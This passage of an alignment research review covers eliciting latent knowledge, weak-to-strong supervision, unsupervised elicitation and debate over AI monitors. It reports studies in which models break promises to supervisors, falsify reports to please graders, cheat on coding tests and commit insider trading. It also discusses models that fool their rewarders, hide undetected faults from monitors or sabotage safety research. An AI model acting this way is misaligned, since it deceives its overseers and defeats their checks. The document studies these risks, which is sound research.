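The post's remedy is to treat weak labels as limited evidence. Each label would make a conclusion somewhat more likely, for example by doubling its odds, but later labels would count for less and less, so that the combined influence of all the labels stays below a fixed limit. Without that limit, endless weak labels would eventually outweigh everything the student knew. The limit would keep the student from becoming a perfect mimic, but it probably wouldn't make superhuman performance any more likely, according to the post.

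### What people call a tree

Researchers might try to avoid labels by asking for the truth in plain language, since a model that understands English should know the difference between a diamond that is there and one that only appears to be. A forum post on human abstractions uses the concept of a tree to argue that this works less well than it seems to.

People have a mostly unconscious procedure for deciding whether a thing is a tree. Learning this procedure helps a model trained on human text predict what people will call a tree. But the procedure can go wrong, so people who see a good enough fake will write about it as a tree. To predict their writing, the model has to represent what they would say about the fake. Representing what they would say after years of studying botany would help much less.

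People do mean more by "tree" than whatever looks like one to them, since they would stop calling the fake a tree if they learned what it was. The post describes this intended meaning as the result of refining one's understanding indefinitely, but notes that the process might never settle on one answer or might take far too long. A model might have no internal representation that matches this meaning, because nothing in its training required one.

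Adding words such as "actually" doesn't solve the problem, because the model also learned what "actually" means from how people use it. If someone asks whether the object is actually a tree, the model can answer as a person would after a closer look. Even a model that interprets the request correctly may be unable to fulfil it. The post gives the example of a person with a simulation that tracks every molecule in a scene. Knowing exactly what the questioner wants does not help this person find the tree among the molecules.

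In the comments on the post, one reader expected the problem to go away once models act in the world and people reward them for results, since a model asked to cut down a tree would have to learn which things are trees. The author replied that a model could still fool the person giving the reward, for example by cutting down the tree and putting a papier-mâché one in its place. Another commenter suggested that ordinary human concepts might be good enough for a system that only has to be honest and help build its successor. The author found this plausible, and said the argument was about systems far beyond human ability.

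The argument is most convincing for models that learn only from text. Even such a model can sometimes predict better by tracking the truth than by tracking what people believe. A log of instrument readings depends on what happened, not on what the engineers thought, and a report of a hoax may include both the fake and its later exposure. If the true concept also helps predict text like this, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would suggest, the model may learn both that concept and people's version of it. Burns and colleagues' plan depends on this. Their stated assumptions include that a future model will have a concept such as honesty in a form people would endorse if they understood what the model understands, and that this form will be natural enough to elicit.

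A few facts might be enough to tell the two versions apart. The post discusses an argument, credited to Collin Burns, that answers to a few questions beyond human knowledge would in principle identify the truth inside a model. One example was whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, which nobody knew when the post appeared. Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, but most mathematicians already believed it, so a human simulator would have given the same answer. Useful test questions are ones that experts confidently got wrong, where the error was discovered only after the model's pretraining.

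### Learning what the grader wants

A model trained by reinforcement learning may learn to predict how its grader, whether a person or an automatic system, will score its answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves just like one that does what they intend. The labels in the vault example leave the same ambiguity.

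To separate the two, the researchers changed what models believed by finetuning two copies of one model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents stated that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty. The other's stated the reverse. If each copy then behaves in the way its documents say the grader rewards, the model is putting what its grader rewards above what its developers want.

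The documents have to describe both the grader's preference and the users'. When documents in early trials described only one party's preference, models assumed that the other parties shared it, so a model that followed the grader's taste might have been trying to please users.

Højmark and colleagues tested copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

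| Stage of the run | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy kept its promise mainly when it believed the grader wanted honesty. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a regulatory report. The researchers also measured neutral habits, such as whether the model used single or double quotation marks in its code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while its preferences between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

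The researchers deliberately trained models to please the grader, users or leadership, and the method usually identified the right party. However, on three of four tests it found that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues think this model's training was too weak. The growth during the o3 run was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the others.

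These results don't show that a human simulator has formed inside a model. The grader in the documents was automatic, and the researchers told the models what it rewarded, whereas a simulator would have to infer a person's opinion. But the study provides direct evidence for one part of the worry, because continued training made the model's behaviour depend more on its representation of whoever was scoring it. Burns and colleagues studied finetuning, not reinforcement learning, so their finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes doesn't settle what would happen here.

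The study also shows that text about what different parties reward can affect supervision. The documents described only those rewards, not how AI models behave, yet the late copy changed its behaviour to suit. Real pretraining data includes many descriptions of how companies grade their models. A future model could use these to predict its graders, just as it uses textbooks to answer science questions.

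### Leaving the labels out

If human labels teach a model to copy human errors, one response is not to use any. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), in which a pretrained model labels its own training data. The method searches for a set of labels that makes the following score as high as possible:

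*U* = *αP* − *I*

*P* is high when the model can confidently predict each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single idea. *I* counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. *α* sets the balance between them. The search typically starts with eight random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and repairs contradictions as they arise. The researchers then finetune the model on the finished labels.

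The table compares accuracy after training on ICM's labels with accuracy after training on the dataset's labels. The dataset's labels are the correct ones except in Alpaca, where they are individual people's judgements.

| Task | Labels from the dataset | ICM |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Telling facts from common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% |
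| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% |

Human annotators were right only about 60% of the time on the blog posts. The model scored well above that without correct labels. This is probably the closest any of these experiments comes to drawing out knowledge people don't share, because few people could say what reveals an author's gender. But gender is a familiar concept, and the blog collection dates from 2006, so the posts could have been in the pretraining data along with details about their authors.

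The TruthfulQA result is some evidence against the human simulator, because the method could have settled on popular misconceptions, which also form a coherent set of answers. But the web contains many articles correcting these misconceptions. A model that simulated a well-informed person would score as highly as one that reports the truth, so the test can't distinguish between them.

Wen and colleagues say they cannot rule out contamination for Llama because they had no access to its pretraining data. Their best response is an experiment on Claude 4 Sonnet, using training conversations that were certainly not in its pretraining data. An assistant trained with ICM's labels scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower ones on maths and coding. Leaked answers are therefore an unlikely explanation for the result.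 However, the concepts of helpfulness and harmlessness had still leaked through pretraining, and the method depends on the model having them.

The researchers showed this dependence with a deliberately impossible task. They created pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. The model had to judge which poem was better without being told about this preference. ICM did no better than guessing. The model surely had the concept of the sun, but nothing connected it with the quality of a poem. A method without labels can work only if the wanted concept is the one the model applies to the task by default.

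*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. It treats a set of answers as coherent if the pretrained model can describe it briefly, meaning that the model assigns the whole set a high probability. Searching for coherence therefore favours whatever pretraining made probable. This works well if pretraining favours the truth, but the search will return common opinion if pretraining favours that instead.

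Suppose that labels based on popular belief take 30 fewer bits to describe than labels based on the truth. A search for the shortest description will then lead to popular belief. Correct human labels could reverse this result, but only if they cover questions where popular belief and the truth disagree. If each such label added 3 bits to the description based on popular belief, relative to the one based on the truth, eleven labels would be enough. People find it easy to label the questions where the two agree, but those labels would make no difference.

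In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when something else is more salient than the truth. They used a related method in place of ICM that needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier answers. They also tested several kinds of probe. In another test, they trained on easy questions with correct labels and tested on harder ones, which is close to Christiano and colleagues' starting point for the reporter.

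In one test, each maths problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Adding this opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The character's opinion seems to have been much more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar. This is the human simulator problem on a small scale, since the methods partly tracked what the character believed instead of what was correct.

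Another test used political statements labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method's answers still matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The plain request did not direct these methods to the right concept, even though both concepts were familiar.

The methods were also bad at recognising questions without a factual answer. On a mixture of maths solutions and political opinions, they were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. Combining many probes, or adding some training on easy labelled questions, helped in some cases but not reliably.

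These tests used Llama models with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, and a larger model might represent truth more saliently. They also didn't cover finetuning or the weak-to-strong methods themselves, although the confidence loss relies on the student's own predictions in a similar way. Canavan and colleagues worry most about failures that nobody notices. They could see that a method had sorted statements by politics instead of accuracy because they had an answer key, which people who use these methods because they cannot judge the answers would lack.

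## Does pretraining knowledge weaken the test or support optimism?

Many alignment researchers see it as good news that language models learn concepts such as honesty and harm from human writing, even though a model that has learned about honesty may still tell its raters what they want to hear. If a model already has these concepts, developers only have to direct it towards them, which should take much less supervision than teaching them. On this view, leaked concepts are a large part of why weak supervision works, and future systems will have them too.

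### The optimistic reply

Burns and colleagues call an experiment analogous to the future problem if its results don't depend on assumptions that will later break down. By that standard, leakage is a flaw only if it won't also occur in future systems. It probably will, because today's reasoning models are still pretrained language models with further training. Burns and colleagues planned to change their setup if that approach stopped being dominant.

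This argument applies much better to leaked concepts than to leaked answers. A future system will have read about honesty and software faults, so a student that has also read about them is a fair stand-in. But the future system won't have read the answers to questions that nobody can answer, so a test with leaked answers still represents that situation poorly.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts that in 2019, prominent AI researchers were still debating whether an AI system could ever understand human values, since systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned by trial and error in simulations. Pretraining on human text then became the standard method. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work on AI safety at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, told Transformer that the resulting AI "understands human values fairly innately now". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has written that models take on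 many humanlike motivations in pretraining.

An older post, *Alignment By Default*, gave only about a 10% chance that AI development would produce aligned systems without special methods. Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, is "fairly convinced" that this is happening. One of his examples is a test in which an AI trading agent gets inside information about a merger while its colleagues press it for profits. The agent almost never committed misconduct when its instructions strongly discouraged it, but did so close to 100% of the time when they strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the model was trying to work out what people wanted. The test supports that conclusion for insider trading, which has a legal definition and a long record of court cases and news reports.

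Alignment may require only familiar concepts. Burns and colleagues list four things they would want to elicit from a superhuman model: whether an action endangers people, whether a statement is true, whether the model followed an instruction, and whether code contains a security hole. People have written about all four at length. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) goes further, arguing that an AI system with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely, as long as it does so in the situations that matter.

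The optimists also expect to take small steps. Jan Leike leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and is one of Burns's co-authors. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) says people don't have to align a superintelligence directly. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. People could still read and understand this model's work, and it could then work on aligning a superintelligence. Leike expects a series of modest improvements to lead to such a model, so safeguards can improve along with the models.

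In a comment on a post by Evan Hubinger, Garriga-Alonso compares this process to mathematical induction. An aligned model helps align the next one, which is less capable than its supervisor for most of its training and can learn good values during that time. He thinks Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, shows that the starting point is sound. He relies on Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment to support the step from one model to the next.

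### Success where people can check

Hubinger, who leads the alignment stress-testing team at Anthropic, agrees with much of this. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he rates current models as well aligned and calls automating alignment research "a very good plan". But he thinks present success comes from an easy version of the problem, in which researchers can read a record of what a model did, see what went wrong, change the training and check again. The misbehaviour they have found so far was also easy to recognise, because models wrote down their bad reasoning or misbehaved openly in invented scenarios.

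Hubinger wrote in November 2025 that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing their work directly. Oversight would be harder for work that is too long for anyone to review and has no automatic checker.

Leike makes the same concession, calling current work alignment "on easy mode". Once people can't understand a model's actions, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. He also reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, even though much of its scalable oversight research focused on them. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks with available labels don't benefit from reasoning. If so, researchers who need labels may end up choosing questions that a well-read model can answer from familiar standards.

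Another commenter on Hubinger's post replied to Garriga-Alonso's use of the sandwiching experiment with an argument close to the leakage argument. The commenter suspected that the experiment worked because pretraining data includes writing by many experts who answer correctly, so the right prompt or finetuning can make a model answer as they would. No superhuman expert has written anything for a model to imitate. The commenter also doubted that people would add much once AI systems were better than them at every part of a task.

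A researcher who had worked on a follow-up study supported the second point. In the MMLU data, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the assistant. Participants and the assistant seemed to get different questions right, so part of the gain may have come from participants deferring to the assistant when they were unsure. The experiment also had no chain of models, because participants were supervising the same assistant that helped them. It is therefore weak support for Garriga-Alonso's induction step.

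Leakage could affect Leike's plan more directly. He argues that automated researchers can make progress on weak-to-strong generalization and unsupervised elicitation because PGR measures success at both. An automated researcher could test thousands of methods to raise PGR, and if the test questions leaked, it could settle on methods that do worse on latent knowledge. People would have to fix the test before handing the search to automated researchers.

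A commenter on Leike's post argued that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all misjudge the same thing. The commenter also thought that human writing currently anchors a model's judgement, for example by showing how mathematicians explain a proof in words. That anchor would weaken as models move beyond anything people have done.

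### What the plan assumes

Some of these objections date from the beginning of sandwiching. In March 2021, Hubinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commented on a draft of Cotra's proposal. Yudkowsky liked that the proposal confronted a real difficulty, which was that GPT-3 contained a lot of medical knowledge and nobody knew how to make it use that knowledge. He thought sandwiching was a different project, because it tries to get better work from a system than its training data would suggest.

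He also warned against assuming that a method would keep working outside the conditions of the experiment. For example, the model might be too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or training might apply only a little pressure towards a high score. The test situations might also match those in training, whereas a powerful system could create new situations by changing the world it acts in. Yudkowsky wanted researchers to state such conditions openly.

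Burns and colleagues did this in 2023, in an appendix listing what their plan takes for granted.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Pretrained models have no long-term goals and do not deceive | Pretraining alone produces a model with its own aims |
| Elicited concepts withstand training, or training needs to push on them only lightly | The model learns to satisfy the elicited measure without doing what people want |
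| The concepts people care about are natural to the model | The model has only a version that fails in unfamiliar cases |
| Progress is gradual enough | Somewhat superhuman models don't last long enough to help |
| Moderately superhuman models can solve alignment | Only a model too far beyond its supervisors could do it |
| Nobody has to settle hard questions about human values first | Avoiding disaster depends on those questions |

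Burns and colleagues don't claim that these assumptions are true by default. The first has held up well. In 2024, Hubinger gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pretraining would cause catastrophic misalignment by itself, and he has since lowered this to 1–5%.

The assumption about natural concepts matters most for leakage. It combines three separate claims: that the model has a concept such as honesty, that this concept extends to new cases in the way people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands, and that it is natural enough to the model for supervisors to elicit it.

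Pretraining on human text is good evidence for the first claim and some evidence for the third, since weak labels do bring out familiar concepts. The second claim is much harder to test, because it depends on how people would judge if they knew things that no actual person knows. Many versions of a concept can agree on every case in the training data and differ elsewhere.

For example, people generally agree that a report can be dishonest even if every sentence in it is true, because it may leave out whatever would change the reader's mind. If a complete account of a plan would take a lifetime to read, any usable report must leave out nearly everything, and the model has to decide which omissions are honest. Existing writing contains principles, such as including what the reader would most want to know, but applying that principle requires judging what readers would want if they understood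 the plan. Readers might disagree about that, and then there would be no single way of extending the concept of honesty to this case for the model to find.

The appendix suggests eliciting several related concepts and checking that the answers are consistent. A model that calls a plan safe but also says the plan breaks the user's instructions to avoid harm has made at least one mistake. This check can't catch a model whose mistakes are consistent with each other.

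### A monitor for a million lines of code

Suppose developers ask a monitor, a model that checks other models' work, whether a million lines of code are safe to run. No person can review the whole program. Pretraining helps the monitor answer some parts of this question much more than others.

| Part of the question | What pretraining supplies | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as safe | Standards, laws and reports of past accidents | A settled view of harms nobody has considered |
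| Known kinds of fault | Descriptions and many examples | Whether this program contains one |
| Harmful combinations | The idea that two harmless parts can interact badly | Which parts of this program do |
| New kinds of fault | Related ideas from other areas | A name, an example or a test |
| The report | Many examples of honest and dishonest reports | Any assurance that this one is honest |

Suppose the program has 1,000 modules of 1,000 lines each. Security experts can review single modules, so developers train the monitor on the experts' labels. If the monitor has a 99.9% chance of classifying each module correctly and its errors are independent, the chance that it classifies all 1,000 correctly is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

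The modules can also form 499,500 pairs. One module might save passwords in a temporary file to speed up logins, while another uploads temporary files so that engineers can trace crashes. Experts could reasonably pass each module on its own, but together they publish the passwords. The experts' labels don't cover this pair. The monitor still has every concept it needs, since people have written a great deal about stolen passwords, and it only has to work out a fact about the program. The optimistic reply is most convincing in cases like this.

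A new kind of fault is a harder case. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next. It could extract secrets from code that careful reviewers would have passed a month earlier. Everyone who understood the attack agreed that the code was vulnerable, so nobody had to change what "secure" meant to cover the new fact. But they agreed after experts had explained and demonstrated the attack. If a monitor found a superhuman equivalent, it might not provide an explanation that people could follow.

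Researchers could test this by pretraining a student on code and text from before 2018, training it on a weak supervisor's labels for older kinds of fault, and checking whether it flags code vulnerable to Spectre. A second copy trained on correct labels for Spectre would provide the ceiling. A high PGR would be evidence that weak labels can elicit a concept that extends beyond the cases people had in mind.

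None of this would show that the monitor reports what it finds. Developers can plant faults and count how many it catches, but they can only plant faults they can think of. They can also run the program in isolation, but that won't reveal a fault that stays inactive until a certain date. A monitor that had learned to predict its reviewers, like the human simulator in the vault, would do well on the planted faults but not report the others.

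### How much capability comes from beyond human text?

Both sides think today's models still rely heavily on pretraining. Hubinger says that small amounts of reinforcement learning mostly bring out a persona, a character the model learned to imitate from text, and that current training still largely works this way. He expects this to change when developers train models on long real-world tasks, such as running a company, which reward gathering money and influence. Enough of this training could produce a system that pursues long-term goals and pretends to be aligned so that nobody changes them. In 2024, he gave this risk a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, the highest of the three he considered.

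Garriga-Alonso replied that training pressure would have to be extremely strong to move a model away from its benign, humanlike starting point. He added that pretraining data contains hardly any examples of a misaligned superintelligence, so bad personas should stay at a human level and be easy to catch. But if human text can't teach a model to be a superhuman villain, it also can't directly teach one to be a superhuman honest adviser, so the same reasoning weakens the case for optimism.

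*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that reinforcement learning could erode the humanlike part of a network. Pretraining text contains plenty of reasoning by clever people but almost none by far smarter minds. If training rewards reasoning that is better than any person's, the parts of the network that predict people will contribute less to the rewarded answers, so training will weaken them relative to parts that don't depend on human examples. According to the post, developers can easily select for "helpful" and "harmless" now, but this probably won't last. One commenter objects that the network has no values of its own and only simulates personas, which training can shift quite easily.

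Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, also expects later AI systems to differ sharply from current models. According to the interviewer in Doom Debates' *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, he thinks they will be much less friendly than today's Claude.

The evidence so far is mixed. Leike writes that early reasoning models, which were trained with much more reinforcement learning than their predecessors, lied and cheated on coding tests. By the end of 2025, automated audits found much less misconduct in newer models from several companies. At Anthropic, a modest amount of extra training data had reduced one serious kind, in which a model acts against its own developers or users, to almost nothing. So developers were able to limit misconduct after at least one large increase in reinforcement learning. But the audits used an AI judge and scenarios that people could understand.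 And in Højmark and colleagues' o3 run, which had no safety training, the model became more responsive to its grader as training went on.

Nobody in this debate offers a measurement of how much capability comes from beyond human text. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes reasoning training as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models" to form their own chains of thought. His wording suggests elicitation, at least for the first reasoning models. The random-reward experiments also showed that training can bring out a skill without teaching it. To estimate the share, researchers could give a pretrained model thousands of attempts at problems its reasoning version can solve. The problems it never solved would be the best candidates for new capability. Researchers could then use the reasoning model as the strong student and compare PGR on the problems the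 pretrained model did and did not solve, adjusting for difficulty.

Garriga-Alonso also counts on being able to read models' reasoning. In a commentary on Pachocki's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists as one of the essay's main points that such monitoring is becoming less effective. If that continues, people could find it harder to notice when a model stops thinking in human terms.

### Do familiar concepts extend to unfamiliar cases?

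Yudkowsky and Cotra already disagreed about this in 2021. Cotra's draft used the word "pessimal" for the assumption that a model will generalise in the worst way consistent with its training. Yudkowsky replied that this aptly described all experience with machine learning, unless generalising only meant handling another example of the same kind. Cotra said that many researchers saw a lot of humanlike generalisation in neural networks, although she wasn't sure who was right.

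Language models have since shown humanlike generalisation, both good and bad. Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in training could become misaligned in many other ways. Telling the model that cheating was allowed reduced the effect. Garriga-Alonso takes this to mean that cheating normally makes the model see itself as bad. If he is right, an idea about character that the model learned from human writing affected its behaviour in situations the training never covered. That would support the view that such concepts generalise widely, although one bad lesson can evidently generalise just as widely.

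Hubinger suggests using leakage deliberately. In an experiment he describes, researchers trained a model on invented documents about a type of AI system that exploits its graders, then trained it to show some of the habits the documents described. It then showed the others without being trained to. Developers could likewise write about every quality they want in an aligned model and train directly only on those that are easy to check. The experiment is good evidence that written descriptions can fill gaps in supervision. However, the documents described all the habits, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do in a case that no document describes.

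The results on unsupervised elicitation are less encouraging. In Canavan and colleagues' tests, most methods sorted ordinary political statements that people could check by their leaning when the task was to judge accuracy. In his 2021 exchange with Cotra, Hubinger would have preferred projects that aim to make GPT-3 honest, but Cotra persuaded him that this goal could lead researchers to focus on errors that people can easily notice. Many tests of honesty still have this limitation, because their designers need to know which answers are honest.

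### How large is each step?

The argument from small steps depends on each model being close enough to the last. Hubinger and another commenter disagreed about whether the gaps are growing, partly because they used different scales. Hubinger relied on the evaluation group METR, which rates tasks by how long they take people and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length has doubled at regular intervals. If successive models manage tasks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, the gap grows from one hour to four, but each model still manages tasks twice as long as the last.

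The commenter preferred the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates models by their benchmark scores and has risen at a roughly steady rate. The commenter thought ratings based on how often one model beats another showed a similar trend. On either scale, the gap between models isn't growing. The commenter also suggested interpreting METR's results by splitting an 8-hour task into two halves, so that a model with a 50% chance of completing each half would complete both about 25% of the time. Hubinger replied that supervising a smarter system may not divide into parts like this.

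None of these scales measures how hard it is to supervise the next model. Weak-to-strong experiments come closer to measuring this, but their results depend on the task. In chess, PGR fell as the gap between supervisor and student widened, and training through models of intermediate size helped. On the language tasks, larger students had higher PGR. Burns and colleagues give an example in which the gap they might need to bridge is at most a 10,000-fold difference in effective computation, which is well within the range they tested. But a given increase in computation may not produce the same increase in ability once models have passed human experts.

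The pace could also change. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Pachocki expects further jumps in capability "of equal or larger magnitude" within a few years, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development. He adds that machine intelligence isn't directly comparable to human intelligence, since a system can become very useful or dangerous by surpassing people at enough things. A model might therefore be superhuman in some parts of alignment research before it is competent in others. This would complicate Leike's plan, which depends on people being able to understand everything a human-level researcher does.

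Errors can accumulate even when each step is small. If each generation passed on its intended values with 99% reliability and nobody corrected the failures, the chance of ten successes in a row would be about 90%. At 95% reliability, it would be about 60%. Developers can correct mistakes they find, which is why Garriga-Alonso expects the chain to be stable. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, describes an argument against relying on such corrections. If systems keep drifting and developers remove only the misalignment they can detect, the kinds they can't detect will remain and become more common.

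Hubinger worries that a misaligned model could speed this up by sabotaging safety research and aligning its successor to itself. He also says that Anthropic still relied heavily on direct human review at the time. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise rejects the idea that current alignment is good enough to hand the problem to an automated researcher, and lists dishonesty and reward hacking among the remaining problems.

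Researchers could test whether errors accumulate by training a chain of models, each on labels from the previous one, while people correct only the mistakes they can see. Steady accuracy along the chain on hidden questions with known answers would support the argument from small steps. If accuracy fell while the visible mistakes disappeared, the chain would be drifting as Redwood Research describes. The hidden questions would have to be free of leaked answers, or later models could answer them correctly from memory even if the supervision was failing.
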